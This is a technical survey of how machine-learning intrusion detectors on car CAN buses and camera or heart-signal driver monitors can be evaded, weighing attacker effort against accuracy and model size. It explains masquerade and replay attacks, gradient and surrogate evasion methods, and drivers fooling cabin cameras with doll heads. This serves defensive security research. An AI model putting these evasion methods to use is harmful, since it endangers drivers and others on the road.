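# Evasion of machine-learning intrusion detectors and driver monitors in vehicles: detection performance against attacker effort

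## In-car networks, driver monitors and evasion: the background

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called control units or ECUs, which run functions such as the engine, the brakes and the lights. They exchange short messages over a shared pair of wires, the Controller Area Network or CAN bus, a standard that the supplier Bosch released in 1986. CAN has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so researchers have developed intrusion detectors, which scan the traffic and flag messages that look malicious or abnormal. Driver monitors, another kind of safety software, infer drowsiness or distraction from a camera, body signals or driving behaviour. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani, 2026) lists Ford, BMW and Volvo among the carmakers that have adopted such techniques.

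Much of this software now relies on machine learning. A classifier learns from recorded examples to label new inputs as harmless or malicious, or a driver as alert or drowsy. It can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail on one that an attacker has altered to mislead it, which security researchers call evasion. A detection rate therefore means little without knowing how much work an attacker would need to lower it.

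### The CAN bus

Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) defines the message format. The relevant fields are an identifier of 11 bits (29 in the extended format), a length code that gives the number of data bytes, and a payload of zero to eight bytes. A checksum follows the payload so that receivers can detect corrupted bits.

The identifier names the message's content, such as "engine speed", not its recipient. Every control unit receives every message and picks out the ones it needs. Some later descriptions, including *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025), call the identifier a destination address, which contradicts Bosch's text. The identifier also sets priority. If two units start to send at once, the message with the lower identifier goes through and the other unit waits.

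Messages also have no field that identifies the sender. Each identifier normally belongs to one control unit, but Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that nothing on the bus enforces this, so any node can send messages using another node's identifier. Bosch promised "a very high level of security" in 1991, and the design provides it against accidental errors. The probability that a corrupted message goes undetected is below 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ times the message error rate, and a unit that keeps failing disconnects from the bus. But a forged message has a valid checksum and causes no error, so these checks don't stop it.

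An attacker first has to reach the in-car network. Serag and colleagues list remote routes, such as phone apps, Bluetooth, cellular links and wireless dongles in the diagnostic port, and physical routes, such as the diagnostic port itself or exposed wiring behind a bumper or headlight. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee remotely. Althunayyan and colleagues describe how thieves reached the bus of a Toyota RAV4 through wiring near the headlight, injected messages that unlocked the doors and started the engine, and drove off without a key.

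*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) sorts the attacks available to someone with access to the bus into three types. Fabrication adds forged messages to the genuine ones. Suspension silences a control unit. Masquerade silences the genuine sender and then imitates it, using the same identifier and message timing.

### How an intrusion detector reads the traffic

Control units send most messages at regular intervals, so a detector can look for anomalies in their timing without reading their content. Timing-based detectors, called "flow-based" in the literature, track how often each identifier appears, in what order and at what spacing. They need little computing power, which control units have none of to spare, and they are good at detecting floods and injected messages. They cannot detect a masquerade, because it leaves the timing unchanged. Detecting one requires examining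 the payload or the electrical properties of the signal. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) notes that most learned detectors combine content with timing.

Researchers were slow to study masquerade attacks, the harder case. Koltai and colleagues cite an earlier review of 42 detection methods in which 86% of the works dealt with fabrication and only 7% with masquerade. More recent work has shifted towards masquerade and, with it, towards machine learning. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would choose a masquerade, which leaves payload analysis as the main obstacle, so evasion experiments concentrate on detectors that read payloads.

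Payloads are hard to interpret because each one usually packs several signals together, such as a speed, a warning flag and a counter, and manufacturers keep the layout secret. Some researchers feed the raw bytes to the classifier. Others first infer the layout from how often each bit changes. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) do this in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, then keep only the physical values and flags.

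Some learned detectors are supervised classifiers, which train on messages that people have labelled harmless or malicious. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) trained five of these, four built from decision trees and one neural network. Each classified one message at a time from its eight data bytes. Supervised classifiers need examples of attacks to train on, and they may miss an attack unlike any of those examples.

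An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. Longari and colleagues describe the two usual designs. An autoencoder compresses its input into a much shorter summary, then rebuilds the input from that summary. Because it has trained only on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal messages well and strange ones badly. A predictor uses the last few dozen messages to forecast the next. In both designs, the anomaly score is the difference between the detector's output and the actual message, and a score above a set threshold raises an alarm. Developers usually derive the threshold from the scores of attack-free traffic held out of training.

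Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a speed signal, scaled to run from 0 to 1, will come in at 0.42, and the threshold is 0.10. A genuine reading of 0.45 gives a score of 0.03 and passes. A forged reading of 0.80 scores 0.38 and sets off the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would catch subtler forgeries but would also flag the genuine reading. (A real score pools the gaps across all the signals in a message or a whole window of messages.)

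The choice of threshold thus trades missed attacks against false alarms, and a count table keeps the two apart. Here is one for an imaginary run of 10,000 messages:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 malicious messages | 270 caught | 30 missed |
| 9,700 harmless messages | 97 false alarms | 9,603 passed |

Recall is the share of malicious messages that the detector catches, here 270 out of 300, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 97 out of 9,700, or 1%. Even at that rate, more than a quarter of the alarms in the table are false, because harmless messages are so much more common than malicious ones.

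The same imbalance makes plain accuracy a poor measure of a detector. Hossain and Moriano used a selection from ROAD, a public set of recordings from a real car on a test stand, with 1,501,845 harmless messages and 49,663 malicious ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 96.8% accurate on this selection. Published results can also contain errors. When Koltai and colleagues tried to reproduce a widely cited detector, they found that its results table appeared to have swapped the figures for correctly detected attacks and correctly passed harmless messages, which inflated the scores. Its authors confirmed the inconsistency.

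Evasion shows up in recall. The attacker alters malicious messages and leaves harmless traffic alone, so the false-alarm count stays where it was.

### How a driver monitor reaches a verdict

A camera-based monitor commonly starts by finding the face and marking points on it. *InCarEmo* (2026), a dataset of recordings from inside cars, uses points around the eye to compute an "eye aspect ratio":

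$$\text{EAR} = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2w}$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the distances between the upper and lower lid at two places, and $w$ is the width of the eye, so the ratio shrinks as the eye closes. A video frame counts as "closed" if the ratio falls below a threshold. The share of closed frames over a period is PERCLOS, the most common camera measure of drowsiness.

The system can then apply a simple rule to judge drowsiness. In *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* (2026), a driving-simulator study, a driver counted as drowsy if PERCLOS reached 0.30 or a single closure lasted two seconds. The threshold for counting an eye as closed varied by driver, because eye shape, lighting and glasses all change the eye ratio. *InCarEmo* instead passes PERCLOS, the eye ratio and a similar mouth ratio, which picks up yawning, to a small classifier.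 *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue, Distraction* detects distraction from iris position and head tilt. It registers an event only if the driver looks away for longer than a set time, so a glance at the mirror is not counted.

Many newer systems skip the hand-made ratios and use a neural network to judge drowsiness directly from images. Salas Yupanqui, Llanque Tipo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, were the main component in 19 of them. That count includes the YOLO family of fast single-pass detectors.

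Detecting fatigue from heart signals takes longer. Elber Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, kept twelve young adults awake through a 30-hour protocol and put them in a driving simulator every two hours. They divided the electrocardiogram from each half-hour drive into 51 five-minute windows, starting 30 seconds apart. For each window, they measured the intervals between heartbeats, discarded implausible ones and computed measures of how much the rest varied. A classifier then used these measures to label the window "rested" or "tired". Its average accuracy exceeded 85% on people whose data it had not trained on. The study took the two labels from the first and last drives and left out the drives in between, so the task was considerably easier than detecting when a driver starts to tire.

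### Evasion and how attackers search for it

Any of these classifiers takes in a list of numbers. One can picture each input as a point in a space with one axis per number: eight axes for eight payload bytes, many thousands for the pixels of an image. The classifier divides that space into regions, such as "flag" and "pass", and the surface between them is its decision boundary. Evasion means finding a small permitted change that carries an input across the boundary. Longari and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem:

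$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x^*}\ \delta(x^*, x) \quad \text{such that } F(x^*) = 0 \text{ and } x^* \in D$$

Here $x$ is the original malicious input, $\delta$ measures the size of the change (the perturbation), $F(x^*) = 0$ means the detector raises no alarm, and $D$ is the set of possible inputs.

The set $D$ is defined differently for cars than for the image classifiers on which most of this research began. A change to an image is usually permitted if a person would not notice it. People do not look at CAN messages, so a changed message only has to remain valid and still have the effect the attacker wants. Hossain and Moriano therefore allow changes only to the data bytes, each of which must stay a whole number from 0 to 255. They keep the identifier and length fixed because, they argue, real control units accept only the identifiers and lengths that the manufacturer configured.

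Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas in poisoning the attacker plants or alters training examples so that the classifier is already faulty when training ends. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by timing, placing evasion at deployment and poisoning at training. Serag and colleagues describe a CAN example of poisoning in which attackers distort the electrical signature of another unit's messages while a detector is still learning it, so that the detector stores the distorted version as genuine.

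The standard evasion methods all use the neural network's gradient to choose changes to the input, because trying changes at random would take very long. For each input number, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the network's score changes when that number rises slightly.

- FGSM, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes a single step, moving every number by the same small amount in whichever direction worsens the classifier's answer.
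- BIM, the Basic Iterative Method, takes several smaller steps of this kind and trims the result back into the permitted range after each.
- PGD, Projected Gradient Descent, is close to BIM but starts from a random point within the permitted range.
- DeepFool treats the decision boundary near the input as if it were flat, steps towards the nearest point just beyond it, and repeats until the input has crossed.

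Decision trees have no usable gradient because their output jumps from one value to another, and an attacker may also have no access to the detector. To get around both problems, the attacker can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, alter inputs until they fool it, and then use them against the real target. Success against a model other than the one an input was made for is called transfer. Hossain and Moriano tested their tree-based detectors this way, using inputs computed on a neural network. According to NIST, transfer works partly because models trained for the same task tend to draw overlapping boundaries. How well an input transfers also depends on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

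### Attackers and their effort

Two kinds of people have a reason to attempt evasion in a car. The first already controls a node on the bus and wants forged messages to pass as genuine. Even the weakest attacker that Serag and colleagues define, who works remotely through an unmodified control unit and obeys every rule of the protocol, can choose the identifier, length and data of each message. Such an attacker might also want harmless messages to set off alarms until people stop trusting the detector, and Hossain and Moriano test for that as well.

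The other attacker is the driver, who wants no warnings. Pakistan Today's *Tesla Driver Monitoring Workaround* (2026) relays reports from China that some Tesla owners fool the cabin camera with plastic doll heads, and Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla So Drivers Can Doze* (2026) puts the price of one at $10. These press reports give no measured success rate, but they fit a pattern of evasion by simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A doll's head changes the camera image substantially, but the driver does not need to keep the perturbation small.

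Ordinary sensor problems belong in neither group, because they can occur without anyone intending them. El Sahmarany and colleagues note that darkness, glare, glasses and hats all degrade camera monitors. A failure rate in poor light measures how often the monitor fails by chance, but not how quickly a person looking for a failure would find one.

The experiments measure the effort of that search in five ways, the first of which is the attacker's knowledge. In the scheme of Longari and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the detector's design, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has the training data but not the model. A black-box attacker has neither and trains a surrogate model on recordings from a similar car. Longari and colleagues simulate the black-box case by splitting one dataset in two, which favours the attacker because the surrogate learns from the same car as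 the detector. NIST uses the terms more loosely. Its grey-box category covers everything between the extremes, and its black-box attacker can usually submit inputs to the model and see its outputs.

The number of these submissions, or queries, is another measure of attacker effort. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. That figure comes from systems that respond to any user, such as cloud services. An intrusion detector that only writes to a log would give an attacker on the bus no responses to learn from.

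Some studies measure how much the attacker changes each message, and others limit the change in advance. Longari and colleagues take the largest change to any field in each malicious message, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average these values over all malicious messages. Hossain and Moriano instead cap the change to each byte and count how many messages evade detection. Computing time also matters, because traffic on the bus continues while the attacker computes a change, and an altered message that is ready too late is useless. This limit does not apply if the attacker can prepare the whole sequence beforehand.

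Finally, altering an attack to evade detection can weaken its intended effect. In the speed-signal example, a forger who has to stay under the threshold can send about 0.51 instead of the planned 0.80, and a car may not react dangerously to 0.51. Experiments differ in whether they check this. Longari and colleagues compare the altered signals with the originals. Hossain and Moriano state that they do not claim their altered messages keep their meaning, so some of the "missed attacks" they count may no longer be attacks.

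## Why accuracy, attacker effort and model size pull against each other

A detector in a car should be accurate, hard to evade and small enough to run on a control unit. Improving one of these often worsens another. The reasons are easiest to see in the simplest kind of classifier, where the attacker's effort can be calculated with a single division.

### Evading a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input number, or feature, by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

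$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

It flags the input if the score $f(x)$ is above zero. The constant $b$ shifts all scores up or down. An attacker whose malicious input scores 5 has to take 5 off the score, and the smallest change that does so is

$$\text{smallest evading change} = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_*}$$

The numerator is the margin, the amount by which the score exceeds zero. The denominator is a norm of the weights, a single number for their overall size, and the right norm depends on how effort is measured. If effort is the total change summed over all features, the norm is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to put the whole change into the feature with that weight. If effort is the largest change to any one feature, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every feature at once. If effort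 is straight-line distance, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose a detector uses five features, the attacker can change each by at most 1, and the margin is 5. With weights (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), changing the first feature by 1 removes the whole margin. With weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the same change removes only 1, so the attacker has to change all five features, and each extra change could stop the attack from working.

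Neural networks are not linear, but they have a similar lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) calculate this bound by dividing the input's score by the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the score can change per unit of movement in the input.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied the idea of even weights to Drebin, a linear classifier that detects Android malware. Its features record details such as whether an app contains a particular permission, system call or web address. They retrained the classifier with a cap on every weight, which spreads its reliance over many features, and then attacked both versions with full knowledge of each model. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, recall fell to 60% after two feature changes in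 the original and fifteen in the capped version. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the original and 0.5 in the capped version, so the attacker's best single change moved the capped classifier's score about a fifth as far.

The capped version caught slightly less malware when nobody was attacking, a pattern that *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) also reports. It also needs more memory and computation, because an evenly weighted classifier has to store and use nearly all of its features, here 10,000, while one with mostly zero weights can skip most of them. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) note in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that embedded systems favour sparse weights for this reason. Their compromise penalises both the largest weight and the sum of the weights during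 training. On spam and malicious PDF files, it kept reasonable resistance to evasion with far fewer non-zero weights, though the fully even version still resisted best.

Evenly distributed weights also stop helping when the attacker can change many features. When Demontis and colleagues allowed this, the malware's features became almost the same as those of harmless apps, and no classifier that reads only those features can tell the two apart, however it is trained. They also tried a version that used only features an attacker cannot delete, but it detected much less malware even without an attack.

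### Accuracy that rests on weak evidence

Drebin lost little accuracy, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which every classifier has to give up either accuracy or resistance to attack.

In a numerical example, each input belongs to one of two classes, "plus" or "minus". One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. Each of a hundred weak features has a mean of +0.3 for the plus class and −0.3 for the minus class, with a variance of 1. One weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. But the average of all hundred has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it is at least three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses this average is about 99.9% accurate.

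Now the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.6 towards the other class. The shift is small compared with each feature's natural scatter, but it moves the centre of the averages from +0.3 to −0.3, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate, because a shift of 0.6 turns +1 into +0.4, which is still positive.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier mislabels a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under this attack is at most $19\delta$. That limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 76% for one with 96%.

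The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one in the 95% of cases where the strong one is right, so these inputs look just like the original 5%. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of them wrong. More training data would not change this, because the limit comes from the problem itself.

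Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training produces a standard linear classifier with over 99% accuracy on normal inputs but under 1% under attack. Training against the attack instead produces the classifier that relies on the strong feature.

### Different attackers favour opposite designs

The Drebin experiment favours spreading the weights, and the example of Tsipras and colleagues favours concentrating them. The two disagree because their attackers have different limits. Drebin's attacker changes a few features completely, while the other attacker changes all of them a little. The same two classifiers can face both:

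| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Every feature shifts by 0.6 | Features the attacker must change, by 2 each, to hide a typical input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 15 |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 1 |

Demontis, Russu and colleagues explain the pattern with an earlier mathematical result. Training a linear classifier against worst-case noise is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, which must use the norm that matches the noise. If the attacker makes a few large changes, the training should penalize the largest absolute weight, which evens the weights out. If the attacker makes many small changes, it should penalize the sum of their absolute values, which drives most weights to zero. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018)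 likewise used sparsity to defend a classifier of handwritten digits against small changes to every pixel.

Longari and colleagues, like Hossain and Moriano, measure an attack by its largest change to any one field or byte, so their attacker resembles the one in the Tsipras example. For a linear detector, the sparse design that resists such an attacker would also be the smaller one. But an attacker forging messages on the bus isn't limited to small changes, so a detector tuned to resist many small changes could fail against someone who rewrites a single byte.

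### Small networks can fail to learn

The usual way to harden a neural network is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted change that most worsens the network's answer on each example, then adjusts the network to get the changed example right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

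$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $S$ for the set of permitted changes and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part the designer's.

Training a network to withstand altered inputs takes more capacity, roughly the number of adjustable parameters, than ordinary training does. Suppose the training examples are dots of two colours that a straight line can separate, and each dot is surrounded by a square containing every permitted change to it. The line may cut through some squares, so the network needs a boundary that winds between them, which takes more capacity than a straight one.

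Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They started with a small convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks learned the digits well under ordinary training, but after adversarial training with PGD, the multi-step attack, they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks did learn under adversarial training, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as network size increased.

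High accuracy could hide the same failure in an intrusion detector. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm would still have high accuracy on the ROAD selection. A detector small enough for a control unit may also be too small for hardening to work.

Large networks also lose accuracy on unaltered images when they are trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network on unaltered images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under their 20-step attack.

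Small networks struggle partly because of how people train them. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that good settings often exist for a small network, but that training at full attack strength from the start fails to find them. Raising the strength gradually helps. One can also train a large network and then prune the connections that matter least. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) found that pruning had little effect on resistance to evasion as long as the hardware had no faults.

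Another route is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large hardened one. A size limit on the finished model is therefore less restrictive than a limit on the model during training. A carmaker can train on large computers and shrink the result, provided it checks recall under attack again afterwards. Recent papers advocating distillation still treat size as a constraint. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes accuracy under attack as much more sensitive to capacity than ordinary accuracy is, and *CARD* (2026) calls strong resistance in compact networks "difficult".

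### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied to Tsipras and colleagues that the conflict need not arise in real data. In the constructed example the classes overlap. Suppose instead that every malicious input lies at least $2r$ away from every harmless one. A classifier can then compare the distances to the two classes:

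$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{harmless}) - \text{dist}(x, \text{malicious})}{2r}$$

A malicious input is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so it scores at least 1. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so its score stays above zero. The classifier makes no errors on either class, with or without an attack of that size.

Yang and colleagues checked four real image collections for such a gap. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different categories differed by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Published attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031, so the gap is more than three times the size needed. The other three collections also had large enough gaps, two of them only after a few mislabelled or very noisy images were removed.

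Networks trained in practice fall well short of this. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy and 0% under attack. The most resistant network had 84.5% accuracy and 48.6% under attack. It was trained with TRADES, a method that penalises a network for changing its answer when a training image is altered slightly. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, because the hardened networks fitted their training images almost perfectly and did much worse on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap. On a collection of house-number images, it raised one TRADES network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

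The loss of accuracy also depended on model size. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST. Under the strictest TRADES setting, the smaller network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.5%, while the larger network's accuracy did not fall.

The argument is sound, but vehicle data probably lack the gap between classes that it requires. A forged message that reports 60 km/h can contain the same bytes as a genuine one, so there may be no gap at all for a classifier that reads one payload at a time. Comparing each message with earlier ones can restore some separation. Drowsiness has no natural gap either, because drivers tire gradually. In their heart-signal study, Elber Duverger and colleagues created a gap by leaving out the drives between the first and the last.

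Theory from 2025 and 2026 connects this gap to model size. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) asked how many parameters a network needs to label every training example correctly and keep each label fixed under small changes. The answer depends on $\rho$, the size of the permitted change divided by half the distance between the closest examples of different classes. If $\rho$ is tiny, keeping the labels fixed needs no more parameters than plain memorisation, up to logarithmic factors. But for 1.55 million eight-byte messages, the size of the ROAD selection, "tiny" means below about one in 20 million.

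At larger ratios, the network size needed depends heavily on the number of input features, $d$. Kim and colleagues proved that for some datasets with more examples than features, the network's first layer needs at least $\rho^2 d$ units. With $\rho = 0.5$, the minimum is 2 units for an eight-byte payload and 2,500 for a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale camera image.

Other results point the same way:

- Von Berg and colleagues proved that a classifier which fits $n$ noisy examples very closely, and also keeps its boundary far from typical inputs, needs on the order of $n \times d$ parameters. With only about $n$, the boundary must run close to them. The proof makes assumptions about how the data spread out, and it gives a rate of growth, not a count. In their experiments on images, the average distance to the boundary grew with the width of the network and then levelled off.
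- Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, considered resistance on new inputs, not just the training examples. Even for well-separated classes, they found cases in which the required network size grows exponentially with $d$.

These results suggest that a limit on model size hurts a camera-based driver monitor more than a detector that reads single CAN messages. A single message has only eight features, so even if the required model size grows exponentially with the number of features, it stays manageable. A detector that reads a window of 40 messages has 320 features and falls between the two. None of the proofs concerns vehicle data, so only tests on recorded traffic can show whether a larger detector resists evasion better in practice.

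The conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack shrinks when model size is unlimited. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers whose boundary can take any shape. They proved that resisting changes of size $\varepsilon$ moves the boundary away from its ideal position by an amount of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. This is compatible with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attacker's shift of 0.6 is as large as the distance between the class averages.

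### Moving the alarm threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold $t$ makes evasion harder without retraining or a bigger model, but causes more false alarms. The attacker has to bring the score $f(x)$ below $t$, so the margin in the linear formula becomes $f(x) - t$, which grows as $t$ falls.

The average of the hundred weak features shows how much accuracy trades off against attacker effort. If the plus class is malicious and the minus class is harmless, the averages scatter around +0.3 for malicious inputs and −0.3 for harmless ones.

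| Alarm if the average exceeds | False alarms per 10,000 harmless inputs | Shift per feature that hides a typical malicious input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 13 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 228 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 1,587 | 0.5 |

Each step down in the threshold adds 0.1 to the attacker's effort, but the step from 0 to −0.1 multiplies false alarms by 17, and the next multiplies them by another 7. False alarms rise steeply in any detector once the threshold reaches the range where most harmless scores lie, though the exact figures here depend on the bell-shaped distribution of scores in this example.

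The 1% false-alarm rate in the Drebin experiment may be tolerable for someone who installs a few apps a month, but a CAN bus carries far more traffic. At that rate, the 1.5 million harmless messages in the ROAD selection would produce about 15,000 false alarms. A carmaker will want a far lower rate, which requires a higher detection threshold and so makes evasion easier.

Comparisons between detectors also have to hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Demontis and colleagues fixed it at 1%, and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) fixed it at 0.5% in its tests on Android malware. Otherwise, a developer could lower the threshold in the table from 0 to −0.1 and report that evasion takes a third more effort, although the classifier is the same.

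## Six anomaly detectors tested on recorded car traffic

A research group at Politecnico di Milano has measured evasion on real CAN traffic in three studies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks* (Longari, Noseda and colleagues, 2023) attacked seven detectors by flipping single bits of the payload. *Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues, 2024) used gradient methods instead, against six detectors. The 2025 study by Longari and colleagues kept those six, added a second dataset and tested attackers who knew less. All six are anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic.

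### The recordings and the detectors

The main recordings come from an Alfa Romeo Giulia and cover about two hours of city and highway driving. They contain no attacks, so the researchers wrote synthetic ones into the log. In the 2024 study, each attack consisted of ten sequences of 25 messages for each of twelve message types, where a type means all the messages that share one identifier. The results below concern four kinds of attack:

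- A replay attack replaces genuine messages with others that the same control unit sent earlier.
- An injected replay slips the old messages in between the genuine ones and leaves the real sender running.
- A gradual change also replays old messages, but moves one signal step by step to a new value.
- Fuzzing fills the signals with random values.

The 2025 study also used the Car Hacking dataset, a public collection of traffic from a different car. The dataset includes forged gear and engine-speed readings.

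The smallest of the six detectors is an autoencoder with two layers of 16 units, which processes one message at a time. Four others predict the next message of a given type from the 39 before it. They use recurrent networks, which process a sequence in order and keep a memory of earlier inputs. Two use LSTM memory cells and two use a lighter kind called GRU. Each kind has a short version with two layers and a long version with four.

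The largest detector is CANdito, an autoencoder that takes in 40 messages of one type and reconstructs them all. Longari, Nichelini and colleagues (2022, *CANdito*) built it by shrinking an older detector, CANnolo. They halved every layer, dropped counters and checksums from the input, and replaced raw bits with signal values. The smaller network was better at most tasks. On masquerade attacks that altered one or more signals, CANdito's recall was 91% and CANnolo's was 64%, partly because CANnolo had overfitted several message types and partly because CANdito set its threshold differently. CANdito also took about 0.45 milliseconds per message, less than half of CANnolo's time. Messages in the Giulia recordings arrived every 0.4 milliseconds on average, so CANdito would fall slightly behind if it checked all the traffic.

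CANdito's false alarms are a bigger problem. The threshold was the 99.99th percentile of scores on attack-free traffic, which should give one false alarm in 10,000 windows. On a different drive, CANdito wrongly flagged 2.3% to 2.9% of harmless windows, over 200 times the expected rate. A single message type caused 18% of these false alarms, because some of its bits had stayed constant through all the training drives before they began to flip. At 2,500 messages, or about 62 windows, per second, this amounts to one or two false alarms every second.

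Cerracchio and colleagues set even looser thresholds, at the 98th percentile, and accepted false-alarm rates of up to 4.7%, which are too high for any carmaker to ship. Lowering the false-alarm rate to a tolerable level would also lower recall, so the recall figures in these studies are somewhat higher than a usable detector would achieve.

### Replayed messages pass without any evasion

Before altering anything, Cerracchio and colleagues measured how much of each attack the detectors caught:

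| Detector | Replay | Injected replay | Gradual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small autoencoder | 3% | 3% | 66% |
| CANdito | 66% | 73% | 92% |
| Short LSTM predictor | 40% | 79% | 81% |
| Long LSTM predictor | 39% | 78% | 80% |
| Short GRU predictor | 33% | 78% | 80% |
| Long GRU predictor | 30% | 79% | 80% |

All six detected fuzzing almost perfectly, since random values look nothing like normal traffic. Replay is much harder to detect because every message is genuine and only the context is wrong. The values jump when the old sequence starts, or don't fit what the car is doing. The small autoencoder uses no context, and its 3% detection rate on replay is about what false alarms alone would produce.

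The baselines were worse in the 2025 study, which split the recordings to simulate a black-box attacker. The six detectors' recall on masquerade replays ranged from 0% to 36%. These attacks require no machine learning, only a recording and the ability to silence the genuine sender. The supervised detectors that Hossain and Moriano trained on the ROAD recordings had a much stronger baseline, but on other attacks.

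Some of the missed replays may be harmless. The 2022 CANdito paper points out that a replayed sequence may come from the same driving situation as the traffic it replaces. Replacing one stretch of steady motorway driving with another is hard to detect and has very little effect, but a missed replay of this kind still lowers recall.

A detector that compares message types would have more evidence of a replay, because a replayed wheel speed would not match the current engine speed. Longari and colleagues discuss one such detector, CANet, which reads all message types together, and say it detects replays better than CANdito. But their version of CANet took 2.5 milliseconds per message, about six times the average gap between messages.

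Weak baselines also distort the evasion results. A detector that catches 3% of replays can lose at most 3 points of recall, so it looks very resistant to evasion on that attack. Any average over attacks mixes cases where the detector resisted evasion with cases where it had little recall to lose.

### How much the attacker's knowledge is worth

In all three studies, the attacker works on a copy of the detector, or on a surrogate, and alters each forged message in small steps until the copy raises no alarm. Cerracchio and colleagues adapted two versions of BIM and one of DeepFool to CAN signals, rounding each result to a value that the payload can actually carry. The 2025 study then compared three levels of knowledge. Its strongest method lowered recall by these amounts on average:

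| What the attacker knows | Average loss of recall |
| --- | --- |
| The whole detector (white-box) | about 31 points |
| The training data only (grey-box) | about 10 points |
| Neither (black-box) | about 10 points |

The attack lost two-thirds of its effect when the attacker couldn't see the model. Having the exact training data gave no visible advantage over having other recordings from the same car.

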